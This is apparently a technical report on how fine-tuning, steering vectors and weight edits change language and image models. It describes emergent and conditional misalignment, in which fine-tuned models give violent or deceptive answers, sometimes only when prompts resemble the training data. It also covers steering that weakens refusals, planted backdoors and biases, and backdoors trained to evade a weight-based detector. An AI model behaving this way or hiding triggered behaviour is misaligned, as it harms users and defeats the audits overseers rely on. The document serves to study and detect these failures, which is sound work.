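Perin and colleagues generated 2,000 answers to make each steering vector and had a language model discard those that were incoherent or didn't fit the intended behaviour. They then tested the vector at five strengths, generating 200 answers at each. If these 3,000 answers were as long as those in the earlier compute example, generating them would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or 6% of the total for the example LoRA run. Steer2Edit needed a larger search, with 125 combinations of settings per trait.

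This method also requires choosing which weights to edit. Editing the weight matrices that produce the attention output worked best in Llama. Edits to the feed-forward weights controlled the traits less well and made the answers less coherent. Edits to early layers damaged general knowledge more. The layer ranges came from earlier work on the same traits, so a new trait or model may require a new search for suitable layers.

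### When a formula has nothing to work with

The model could already show all the traits in these tests when asked. Teaching a model a procedure that it can't reliably carry out is a different problem. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Writing Weights or Training Them?* on a small Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights.

In one task, the model had to use a person's position and heading on a map to work out whether a landmark was ahead, behind, left or right. In another, StepGame, it had to read a description of how several people or objects were arranged and work out where one was relative to another. The researchers started with a public patch that altered about 0.016% of the weights. It was created by a method in which one language model inspects another's weights and writes code to change them.

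| Model | Landmark task | StepGame | Distances on a map | The same sums about products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 19% | 10% | 13% |
| Public patch | 22% | 34% | 94% | 92% |
| Patch plus rank-1 LoRA | 100% | 99% | 0–2% | 0–2% |

The patch mainly stopped the model from repeating itself. The original model reached the token limit on almost every landmark question, even when the limit was 32,768 tokens, while the patched model usually finished its answers. Shuffling the patch's changes within each grid removed the benefit, so their arrangement mattered, not just their size. The patched model scored 22% on the landmark task, which is not evidence of spatial skill because always giving the same answer would score 25%.

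Five attempts to improve the patch with further edits failed. In one, GPT-6 Astra could examine the model's weights and activations before changing about 85,000 values. With these changes, the model scored 31 out of 128 on the landmark task and 65 out of 200 on StepGame, compared with 34 and 69 for the patch alone in a matching run. Other attempts missed targets that the researchers had set in advance.

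One reason may be that the model had no usable signal to amplify. The landmark task requires comparing the east–west distance with the north–south distance. A simple test for reading the result of this comparison from one layer's activations was right only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The model might still represent the result elsewhere or in a form that the test couldn't detect.

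The LoRA adapter learned both tasks almost perfectly when trained on worked solutions. The solutions mattered more than the adapter's size. A rank-16 adapter trained only on final answers scored 24% on the landmark task and 12% on StepGame. The comparison with formula-based edits is uneven because the adapters had thousands of worked examples and a different computing budget.

Training also had a much worse side effect. With the adapters, the model answered questions about distance as if they were StepGame problems, giving "upper-right" when the choices were points B and C. It did this even on questions about the prices and weights of products, which didn't mention space. The patched model could still solve these problems, so the new procedure had probably displaced the old skill without erasing it. Yang and colleagues suggest mixing some distance questions into the training data to prevent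 this, but they haven't tested it.

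## Testing what else has changed

Yang and colleagues noticed that their adapter had ruined the model's arithmetic only because they asked questions unrelated to the training. A developer who measured only the two target tasks would probably have released the model.

### A basic test

A test for side effects needs to run the old and changed models on the same prompts with the same settings, because many of the changed model's faults may have existed before the change. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built the EMERGE benchmark around this comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The first five steps below follow EMERGE's design, and the sixth matters for adapters and steering vectors.

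1. Run both versions on prompts outside the subject of the training. For a model fine-tuned on insecure code, leave out requests for malware.
2. Fine-tune another copy on the same prompts with good answers. If it shows the same fault, the content of the answers isn't the cause.
3. Generate several answers to each prompt and have judge models score each one for a specific behaviour and, separately, for coherence.
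4. Test unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.
5. Count refusals.
6. Repeat the test at every strength that someone might use.

EMERGE has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Some behaviours start from a much higher rate than others, so the researchers divide each increase by the room left for it:

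shift = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate)

A rise from 2% to 12% gives 0.10, and a rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.50. The second rise is only twice as large in percentage points, so the raw rates are worth checking too.

Testing only one ability can miss damage to others. Perin and colleagues tried a weight edit, derived from fine-tuning, that lowered Llama's general-knowledge score from 68% to 64%. Someone might accept that drop, but the same edit cut the model's arithmetic score from 77% to 0.3%.

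Refusals need two tests, because a model can refuse too little or too much. One test uses harmful requests that the model should refuse. The other uses harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending violence as a way to make quick money. Models trained on secure code didn't do this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

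The measured size of the effect depends on the questions, and questions fixed in advance give the fairer estimate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions it had picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only two became misaligned with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion weights.

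Domingues and colleagues tested eight smaller models on 13 datasets, most of which weren't about code. The table shows averages over the datasets.

| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability, points | Change in coherent answers, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
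| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Size clearly isn't the only factor, since the worst-affected model has 14 billion weights. But the two studies conflict less than they seem to. On average, insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions in Domingues and colleagues' models. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that such code rarely affects smaller models. Bad advice about subjects such as finance had a much broader effect.

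The results in the table are tentative because each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. Ministral lost ability as well as good behaviour, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The adapters couldn't reach part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, so its near-zero shift may not mean that it is robust.

Two models with the same misalignment score can still behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the shift in at least one behaviour, most often deception, differed by more than 0.20 between the two models.

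### Why it happens

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. One feature that became more active normally responds to quotes from morally dubious characters. Steering the original model towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment.

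Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, along with those characters' other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned in models that had been behaving normally. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found stories about villains and domination.

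The starting model also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict alignment scores on particular questions from activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning.

### Remedies that only seem to work

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Five of the seven affected runs had a checkpoint with at least 90% of the coding skill and no statistically significant misalignment. Such a checkpoint may still be unsafe. When given adversarial prompts, one early-stopped model behaved much like the fully trained version.

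Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules but found no strong run that was better aligned at the same or lower training loss. The results may be compatible, because a model stopped at 93% of its coding skill has probably not reached the lowest loss.

Another remedy is more training on good data. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment score of their insecure-code model to 0.1% with fewer than 150 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a big improvement after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent recovery disappeared, and another round of bad advice could misalign the model again.

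Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a more serious problem: standard questions can miss misalignment that appears when prompts resemble the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave under 0.4% misaligned answers to the standard questions. When told to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data, it gave 25% misaligned answers. With the same instruction, a model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave 22%.

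Models given further training on up to 10,000 good conversations could also pass the standard test and still misbehave when the prompt contained cues related to code. The same happened with inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompts that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, so that the model is less likely to become bad in general. Even harmless instructions that resembled the statement could set off the misalignment.

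The effect resembles an accidental backdoor. It is easier to look for than a deliberate one because the developer knows the training data. Half of the test prompts could borrow that data's format, vocabulary or subject. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, 20% of the training recipes were for poisonous fish dishes. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip.

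### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also undo some of a model's safety training even when the data contains nothing harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Their own models trained on secure code also showed some decline, so they used those models, not the originals, as the baseline for measuring emergent misalignment.

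Fine-tuned models may still represent a request as harmful when they fail to refuse it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights and found that a simple calculation on their activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that leads to a refusal. If that's right, a repair only has to restore the link between information the model already contains and refusal, which would explain why lost refusals can often be recovered.

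Earlier studies that the 138-model paper reviews link the damage to fine-tuning examples that resemble harmful ones, to unusual examples, and to general instructions rather than examples of one task. These links are not reliable enough to let a developer skip the test, even when the data seems harmless, such as recipes or invoices.

Refusal tests can't replace questions that test for emergent misalignment, though. Rao and colleagues' misaligned models gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but their responses to a standard set of harmful requests stayed largely the same.

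### What steering disturbs

Ong, Sim and colleagues (*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, 2026) steered three language models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and scored every answer on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. A typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, while adding random directions moved it by about 0.007.

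Most of this variation followed one pattern, in which vectors tended to make answers either longer and more explanatory or shorter and blunter, whatever their intended purpose. One model admitted uncertainty more often when steered towards thoroughness, but became less thorough when steered towards admitting uncertainty. Braun and colleagues found a milder asymmetry in summaries, where steering towards toxicity made the sentiment more negative but steering the sentiment hardly affected toxicity. They also found that sentiment vectors led to more invented facts than readability vectors did.

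Adding a vector seems to harm reasoning less than social behaviour. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports side effects on reasoning below 2% in every case, but much larger ones on social behaviours such as flattery. Checking only maths scores would therefore miss most of the damage.

Steering vectors can greatly change how often a model refuses requests, even when they aren't meant to. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness, and measured how often simple attacks got unsafe answers. Depending on the vector, steering raised the attacks' success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

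Li and colleagues could largely predict these changes from the angle between each vector and the direction in the activations that controls refusal. This worked for the five larger models under one type of attack. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship when they measured refusals on borderline requests. The two groups used different models and prompts, so their results may both be right, but refusals still need to be tested even when the angle is favourable.

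A steering vector that weakens refusals may be repairable. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) used gradient descent to find the part of a vector that weakens refusals, then removed it. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the original vectors raised the average success rate of attacks from 1.5% to 12.5%. The repaired vectors reduced it to 2.3% and kept most of their intended effect.

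### Steering during training or after it

Anthropic's 2025 study of persona vectors, which represent traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination, compared two ways of steering a model with the same vector. A developer can subtract the vector while the finished model runs, or use a method called preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

A vector added during training already pushes the model towards the bad trait, which reduces the pressure on gradient descent to build the trait into the weights. When the developer removes the vector, the model no longer receives that push.

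*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi, 2025) tested both methods on a practical problem. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased in 20 ways. This training also made the model more likely to hallucinate. They then looked for the strength at which each method brought hallucination back to its original level.

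| Model | Strength | Accuracy on the new facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | None | 6% | Baseline |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | None | 93% | Not the focus of the comparison |
| Steered after training | 2.0 | 37% | Substantially worse |
| Steered during training | 1.25 | 79% | Largely unchanged |

Steering after training suppressed much of what the model had just learned, perhaps because the model can't distinguish new facts from invented ones when neither appeared in its earlier training. Preventative steering lowered accuracy by 14 points, compared with 56 for steering after training. It also did little harm to general knowledge when the researchers used it on clean medical data that didn't cause bad traits.

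These experiments measured ability but not refusals. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using three models, two traits and steering strengths from 0 to 3. General knowledge again changed little, varying by at most 2.1 points in any series of strengths, but refusals did change.

With the hallucination vector, the success rate of attacks from the HarmBench benchmark fell from 61% to 22% in Llama and from 91% to 6% in the larger Qwen model. This improvement was accidental, and much of it may only have reversed damage from fine-tuning on hallucinated answers. The models still showed the hallucination trait at 70% or more.

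The sycophancy vector had smaller effects that depended on the benchmark. In the larger Qwen model, results on HarmBench did not change overall, results on a second benchmark improved slightly, and on a third the model complied with 59% of unsafe requests, up from 42%. Using any one of the three alone would have given the wrong impression. Comparing only the two ends of the strength range can also mislead. In Llama, attack success under the hallucination vector fell to 14.5% at a strength of 2.25, then rose again at higher strengths.

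Tang and colleagues confirmed that preventative steering preserves general knowledge, but they did not confirm that it works better than steering afterwards. They applied the later steering to the original models instead of the fine-tuned ones, so the two methods had different starting points. They also steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all layers, which may be why the trait was so persistent.

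### Undoing the change

Ostermann and colleagues count reversibility as a main advantage of steering and prompting over fine-tuning.

| Change | How to undo it | What the owner must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, steering vector or sampling rule | Stop applying it | Nothing |
| Unmerged adapter | Unload it | Nothing |
| Merged adapter or formula-based edit | Subtract it, or reload the old weights | The adapter, the edit or the old weights |
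| Full fine-tuning, with or without preventative steering | Reload the old weights | The old weights |

Reloading the old file is safer than subtracting a merged change, which may leave small rounding errors. Preventative steering uses a vector but belongs in the last row because the vector is removed before anyone uses the model.

A steering vector can still affect a conversation after the operator switches it off. The earlier answers remain in the text the model reads, and cached values may still include the vector's effect. The operator should clear the cache and start a new conversation.

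More training can repair a model, but it doesn't return it to its original state. After Wang and colleagues retrained their misaligned model, some bad behaviours were still more common than in the original model. The version retrained on health advice also still wrote more insecure code than the version retrained on secure code. It is worth keeping the original file when fine-tuning a model.

### What a full test costs

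Testing a changed model can easily take more computing than making the change. If every EMERGE item needed ten answers of the length assumed earlier, each version of the 8-billion-weight model would write about 32,000 answers. Testing both the old and new versions would take 4.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, more than the example LoRA run.

Judging the answers takes far more compute. One of Domingues and colleagues' two judge models has 70 billion weights, and running it once over all the answers adds about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

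| Work | FLOPs | Multiple of the LoRA run |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a steering vector | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.001 |
| LoRA run | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| Testing the old model and one new version | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 12 |
| Testing the old model and five strengths | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 38 |

At the speed assumed for training, the last row takes a little over eight GPU-hours. Most teams can manage that, but it makes the small amount of computing needed to prepare the steering vector almost irrelevant. Generating one answer per prompt instead of ten cuts the computing to a tenth but widens the margins of error. A matched control adds another training run and another version to test.

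Mapping every side effect takes much more work. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 answers per model and scored each on all 67 behaviours, for about 8.6 million scores per model. They also developed a way to forecast side effects from the unsteered model, which predicted the direction correctly in 68–78% of the cases it flagged. A developer could use such forecasts to decide what to test first, then focus most of its testing on refusals and on the behaviours that would do the most harm if they changed.

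## Checking someone else's model for hidden changes

The tests in the last section require the old model and a rough idea of what changed. A company that buys a model, or a platform that hosts models uploaded by strangers, may have neither, and also has to consider that someone may have hidden a change on purpose.

Anyone who has a model's weight file can look for changes to the weights. Scanning the file cannot reveal changes to the surrounding software, because those leave the weights identical to the published ones.

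Vice and colleagues demonstrated the software version in 2024 with an embedding shift triggered by ordinary words in the prompt. The shift needed no training, but it required control of the running pipeline. Its success rate, measured with an automatic classifier, was as high as 100%. Someone who downloads the weights avoids such a change, but a customer of a hosted service can't download them.

| Check | Access needed | Main cost | Finds changed weights? | Finds changed software? |
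|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file and a trusted hash | Under a minute or so | Yes, if there's a trusted original | No |
| Comparison with a reference | A trusted copy and control of the seed | Two outputs per prompt | If a prompt sets off the change | If a prompt sets off the change |
| Output audit | A public interface | Hundreds of outputs or more | If the change is broad or a prompt sets it off | If the change is broad or a prompt sets it off |
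| Scan of weights or activations | The weights file | Minutes to many GPU-hours | Sometimes | No |
| Code review | The source code and the running system | Staff time | No | Yes, if the reviewed code is what runs |

### File hashes and provenance

A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, so a match with the developer's published hash shows that the buyer has the developer's file. The model could still be compromised if the developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

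When a small company fine-tunes a model, the result has a new hash, and the buyer has nothing to compare it to. The buyer therefore has to rely on provenance, meaning records of who trained the model, from which base model and on what data.

Model files can also contain ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that loading a tampered file can run an attacker's code, and recommends malware scanning as part of the first line of defence. The scan should come before any check that runs the model.

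### Comparison with a reference model

An auditor can run the suspect system and a trusted copy on the same prompts, with the same seeds and settings. If the weights and software of an image model match, each pair of pictures should look almost identical. GPUs can round numbers slightly differently, so it helps to run the trusted copy on two machines first to see how much variation is normal. With a language model, the auditor can make the sampler always pick the top token, or compare token probabilities if the service returns them.

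Comparing pictures in pairs is much more sensitive than counting outputs. Measuring a 5-point shift in the share of women takes hundreds of pictures from each version, but a single pair with a dog in the first picture and a cat in the second justifies an investigation. If the file's hash matches the published one, the cause must be in the software or its settings.

The comparison still works only if a prompt contains the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one of every 1,000 ordinary prompts, 3,000 varied prompts have about a 95% chance of including it. Generating both versions of each picture would take about three hours at 1.78 seconds per picture, the speed reported earlier for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a workstation GPU.

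An auditor who can read the embeddings inside the running system doesn't need to generate pictures. They can compare each embedding with the one the trusted text encoder produces for the same prompt, and the two should match. Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so checking one prompt per token should take only minutes. This would catch an embedding shift triggered by any single token, provided the auditor reads the embedding that reaches the denoiser.

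However, many hosted services don't let customers set the seed. A difference also isn't proof of bad intent, because providers rewrite prompts for good reasons and a legitimately fine-tuned model will differ from its base on many prompts.

### Output audits

Without a reference, an auditor can still look for skewed outputs. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, audited 103 public models without looking inside them. Each model drew three pictures of each of 100 random objects, and software captioned the results. One of their measures compares the objects in the prompt, X, with those in the caption, Y:

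H = 1 − |X ∩ Y| ÷ |X ∪ Y|

If the prompt asks for an apple and the picture shows an apple and a tree, the prompt and the picture share one object out of two, so the score is 0.5. A second measure is how unevenly unrequested objects appear, and a third is the number of pictures in which a classifier can't recognise the requested object.

At the speed above, 300 pictures take about nine minutes. The model-sharing site Hugging Face held about 56,000 text-to-image models when the researchers wrote their paper, so auditing all of them at 300 pictures each would take more than 8,000 GPU-hours.

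An audit like this can find a broad skew but is poor at finding a narrow one. If a model draws a person whenever someone asks for a car, the share of unrecognised objects rises by only 1 percentage point, and only if "car" is among the 100 objects. A high score can also have a harmless cause. Models fine-tuned for an artistic style showed significant bias, but they are meant to change how things look.

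### Finding and removing planted biases

In *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) look for more specific changes. They made 17 image models with planted biases, such as showing doctors in bandanas or people in Nike T-shirts. Each bias was meant to appear only when the prompt contained a particular combination of ordinary words.

Their software generates a few pictures from one prompt and asks a vision-language model to list features that the prompt didn't mention. It flags a feature if at least three pictures show it and

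share of pictures with the feature − expected share > 0.6

If nine out of ten doctors wear a bandana and the expected share is 1%, the difference is 0.89, well above the threshold.

AutoDebias's detection accuracy rose from 68.1% with three pictures to 91.6% with ten, though it reached only 73% for facial features such as moustaches. OpenBias, an earlier tool for finding biases without a fixed list, averaged 31.1% across only two of the five categories. AutoDebias averaged 97% on the same two.

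These figures overstate what an inspector could expect. People had selected the test pictures because they showed the planted bias, and the prompts were already under suspicion. An inspector would first have to find the right prompt. Trying every pair of a thousand common words would mean testing about 500,000 prompts, and generating ten pictures for each would take roughly 2,500 GPU-hours.

To remove a bias, AutoDebias fine-tunes the model for 500 steps on one A100, favouring alternatives such as a surgical cap instead of a bandana. The planted features appeared in 86–90% of pictures before fine-tuning and in 11.8%, 15.7% or 20.4% afterwards, depending on which of three judge models was used. The improvement is large, but the abstract overstates it by describing the remaining bias as "negligible levels".

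The judges also disagreed badly. After Cai and colleagues tried the formula-based edit from *Unified Concept Editing* for comparison, one judge still found the planted racial bias in 95% of the pictures, while another found it in 1.7%, so it's hard to say how much better one removal method is than another. A buyer who finds a planted bias would usually do better to reject the model than to repair it.

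### Searching language models for triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that takes advantage of a weakness in backdoored models, which often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it write, using 510 different sampling configurations.
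2. It collects pieces of text that keep recurring in the results.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The question's tokens pay little attention to the piece, the output becomes more predictable, and the usual answer becomes less likely.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious pieces to see whether they change the model's answers.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual rate could still be as high as about 20%.

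The table compares detection rates on the fixed-phrase backdoors with those of two earlier methods.

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT tries to reconstruct the hidden output, and its running time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. ICLScan is quick, but it required knowing the hidden behaviour in advance.

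Microsoft's scanner needs no training or gradients. If each of the 510 texts were 300 tokens long, generating them with the 8-billion-weight example model would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, less than 1% of the compute for the example LoRA run. Scoring the candidate triggers takes additional compute. Inspectors don't need to find the exact trigger, because partial versions often work. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

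Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but that's only partly true of their tests. For insecure code, they used a code-security checker and gave the warning signs different weights. The scanner also depends on the trigger being a fixed piece of text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with it, and that one wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

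An inspector can also test many possible triggers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no clean version for comparison. In 28 test cases, they tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, each in about 150 prompts. The real trigger caused the bad behaviour most often in 14 cases and ranked in the top three in 17. Gradient-guided searches never recovered the real trigger.

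In this test, the researchers made the inspector's task easier by including the trigger among the candidates and putting every candidate in the right position. The test also takes a lot of computing. Generating 3.6 million answers with an 8-billion-weight model would take about 16 GPU-hours if the answers were as long as those in the earlier examples. Trying every pair of tokens would take more than 40 years on one GPU.

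False alarms are a serious problem for this method. In one Llama model, a typical random token got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model that was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label. A token that causes bad behaviour may only show that the model is easy to manipulate, which is still a good reason not to use it. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of these false triggers by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the link between the weights and the normal behaviour, but this measurement requires gradients.

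Customers without access to the weights have weaker options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts, in the hope that it will produce its own trigger. Across six models, this found the trigger in 2.16% of rounds and gave false alarms in 0.17% of rounds on clean models. At those rates, 140 rounds would have about a 95% chance of exposing a backdoor, but also about a 20% chance of wrongly flagging a clean model. Results varied widely between models, and the method was useless for Llama 3.2, where it found one trigger in 190 rounds on the backdoored model and reported two in 193 rounds on the clean one.

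Triggers based on meaning, such as a future date, are even harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do so from a language model's internal values when they already knew the hidden behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading weights and activations

All of those searches involve running a model that the inspector doesn't trust. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids this by subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's and calculating how strongly the difference responds to each token in the vocabulary. Some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning, so the method compares the suspect with about five clean fine-tuned models:

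z = (suspect's score − average clean score) ÷ standard deviation of clean scores

Suppose one token scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z-score is 0.5. Another token scores 5 in the suspect model and averages 3 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z-score is 4, which makes it more suspicious than the first.

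In two models with roughly 350 million weights, the method ranked a token from the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. An early version wrongly flagged two of six clean models as backdoored. After Khilar corrected for differences in the overall size of the changes, it flagged none. The method failed completely against attackers who trained the model to pass this test, and their backdoors remained just as effective.

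Such methods may not work on large models. Khilar cites a study of poisoned adapters in which a detector scored 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on one with 7 billion, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, found that detectors were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the type of trigger. A detector that does well on backdoors researchers planted themselves may therefore do worse on backdoors planted by someone else.

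Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors can't be detected even by an inspector who has all the weights. The proofs cover particular kinds of network and assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, so backdoors that came from poisoned training data may still be detectable.

Operators can also check each prompt as it arrives. The method in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) strengthens or weakens an image model's cross-attention and compares the effect with that seen on a small set of clean prompts. The effect is usually different when a prompt contains a trigger. Operators don't have to guess the trigger, but they need access to the model's internals, and the check adds computation to every request.

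### Reviewing the serving code

To check a hosted service for changes outside the weights, a reviewer has to follow a request through the code from start to finish. Any code that rewrites prompts, loads adapters, alters embeddings or activations, or adjusts the sampling needs an explanation. The review takes almost no computing, but it requires a skilled person's time and the provider's cooperation.

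The reviewer also has to confirm that the server is running the code under review, for example by building the software from source and comparing its hash with that of the deployed version. One review isn't enough, because the provider can change the code afterward. Between reviews, the auditor can again compare the model's outputs with those of a trusted copy, using new prompts.

### Does the cost of training protect buyers?

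Buyers can't rely on the cost of computation to keep most attackers from planting a backdoor. Vice and colleagues write that planting one by training requires significant computation, but as an earlier section showed, attackers can fine-tune an existing model cheaply, have a victim pay for the training, or avoid training altogether. Cai and colleagues cite an estimate of only $10–15 for planting a bias in an image model.

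Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that high training costs encourage people to share and reuse models, so an attacker who compromises one popular model can reach everyone who builds on it.

Checking can also take more computing than the attack. The token search above took 16 GPU-hours for one model and one suspected behaviour, and the inspector has to repeat it for every new model. As the computing needed for fine-tuning falls, the main obstacle for an attacker is access, whether by persuading people to download a file, getting poisoned documents into a training set, or gaining control of a running service.

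## Choosing between the methods

Someone who has to change a model's behaviour can narrow the options by answering six questions in order. The first is what access they have to the model, because limited access can rule out a method however well it works.

| Question | In favour of changing the weights | In favour of inference-time control |
|---|---|---|
| What access is there? | The weights file, or a service that fine-tunes | Only a public interface, which usually leaves the prompt and a choice among several outputs |
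| How many outputs will the model produce? | More than the break-even point | Fewer than the break-even point |
| How long must the change last? | As long as anyone has the file | For a campaign, or until the next model |
| How often will the strength or target vary? | Rarely | From one request to the next |
| Who might remove it? | People who run their own copy | Users who can only type |
| What would a failure cost? | Little enough to wait for a repaired file | Enough to need an off switch |

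The answers can favour different methods. A developer may want to adjust the strength of a change every week, which is easier with a steering vector. But if they release open weights, they still have to build the change into the weights, because other people may not apply a separate vector.

### When training pays for itself

A change that takes more computation to create can still take less overall if it saves some on every output. The totals are equal at

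break-even point = one-off cost ÷ per-use cost avoided

Suppose a developer could either put a 200-token instruction in every prompt of the 8-billion-weight language model or train its content into a LoRA adapter. The calculation assumes that

- one training run on 10 million existing tokens is enough, at 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs
- the developer merges the adapter, so it adds nothing per request
- each request has a 100-token question and a 300-token answer
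- both methods work equally well and need the same amount of testing.

Without caching, the instruction adds 3.3 × 10¹² FLOPs per request, so the adapter breaks even after about 97,000 requests. With caching, the instruction adds only 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, and the break-even point rises to 8 million requests. Trying five learning rates would multiply both break-even points by five. Leaving the adapter unmerged hardly changes the break-even point without caching, but raises the one with caching to tens of millions of requests, because running the adapter takes almost as much computation as the cached instruction.

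The savings are small, though. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, reading the uncached instruction takes about 8 milliseconds, so 100,000 requests add less than 14 minutes of GPU time. Saving that much is not worth an afternoon of a developer's time preparing training data.

For images, the one-off training can take much more GPU time. The fairness fine-tuning run described earlier took 384 GPU-hours, or 1,382,400 seconds. If a picture normally takes 2 seconds of GPU time to generate, a method without retraining that takes 13.07 times as long adds 24.14 seconds per picture, so training uses less GPU time overall after about 57,000 pictures. If the method takes only 1.004 times as long, it adds 0.008 seconds per picture, and that point comes after about 170 million pictures.

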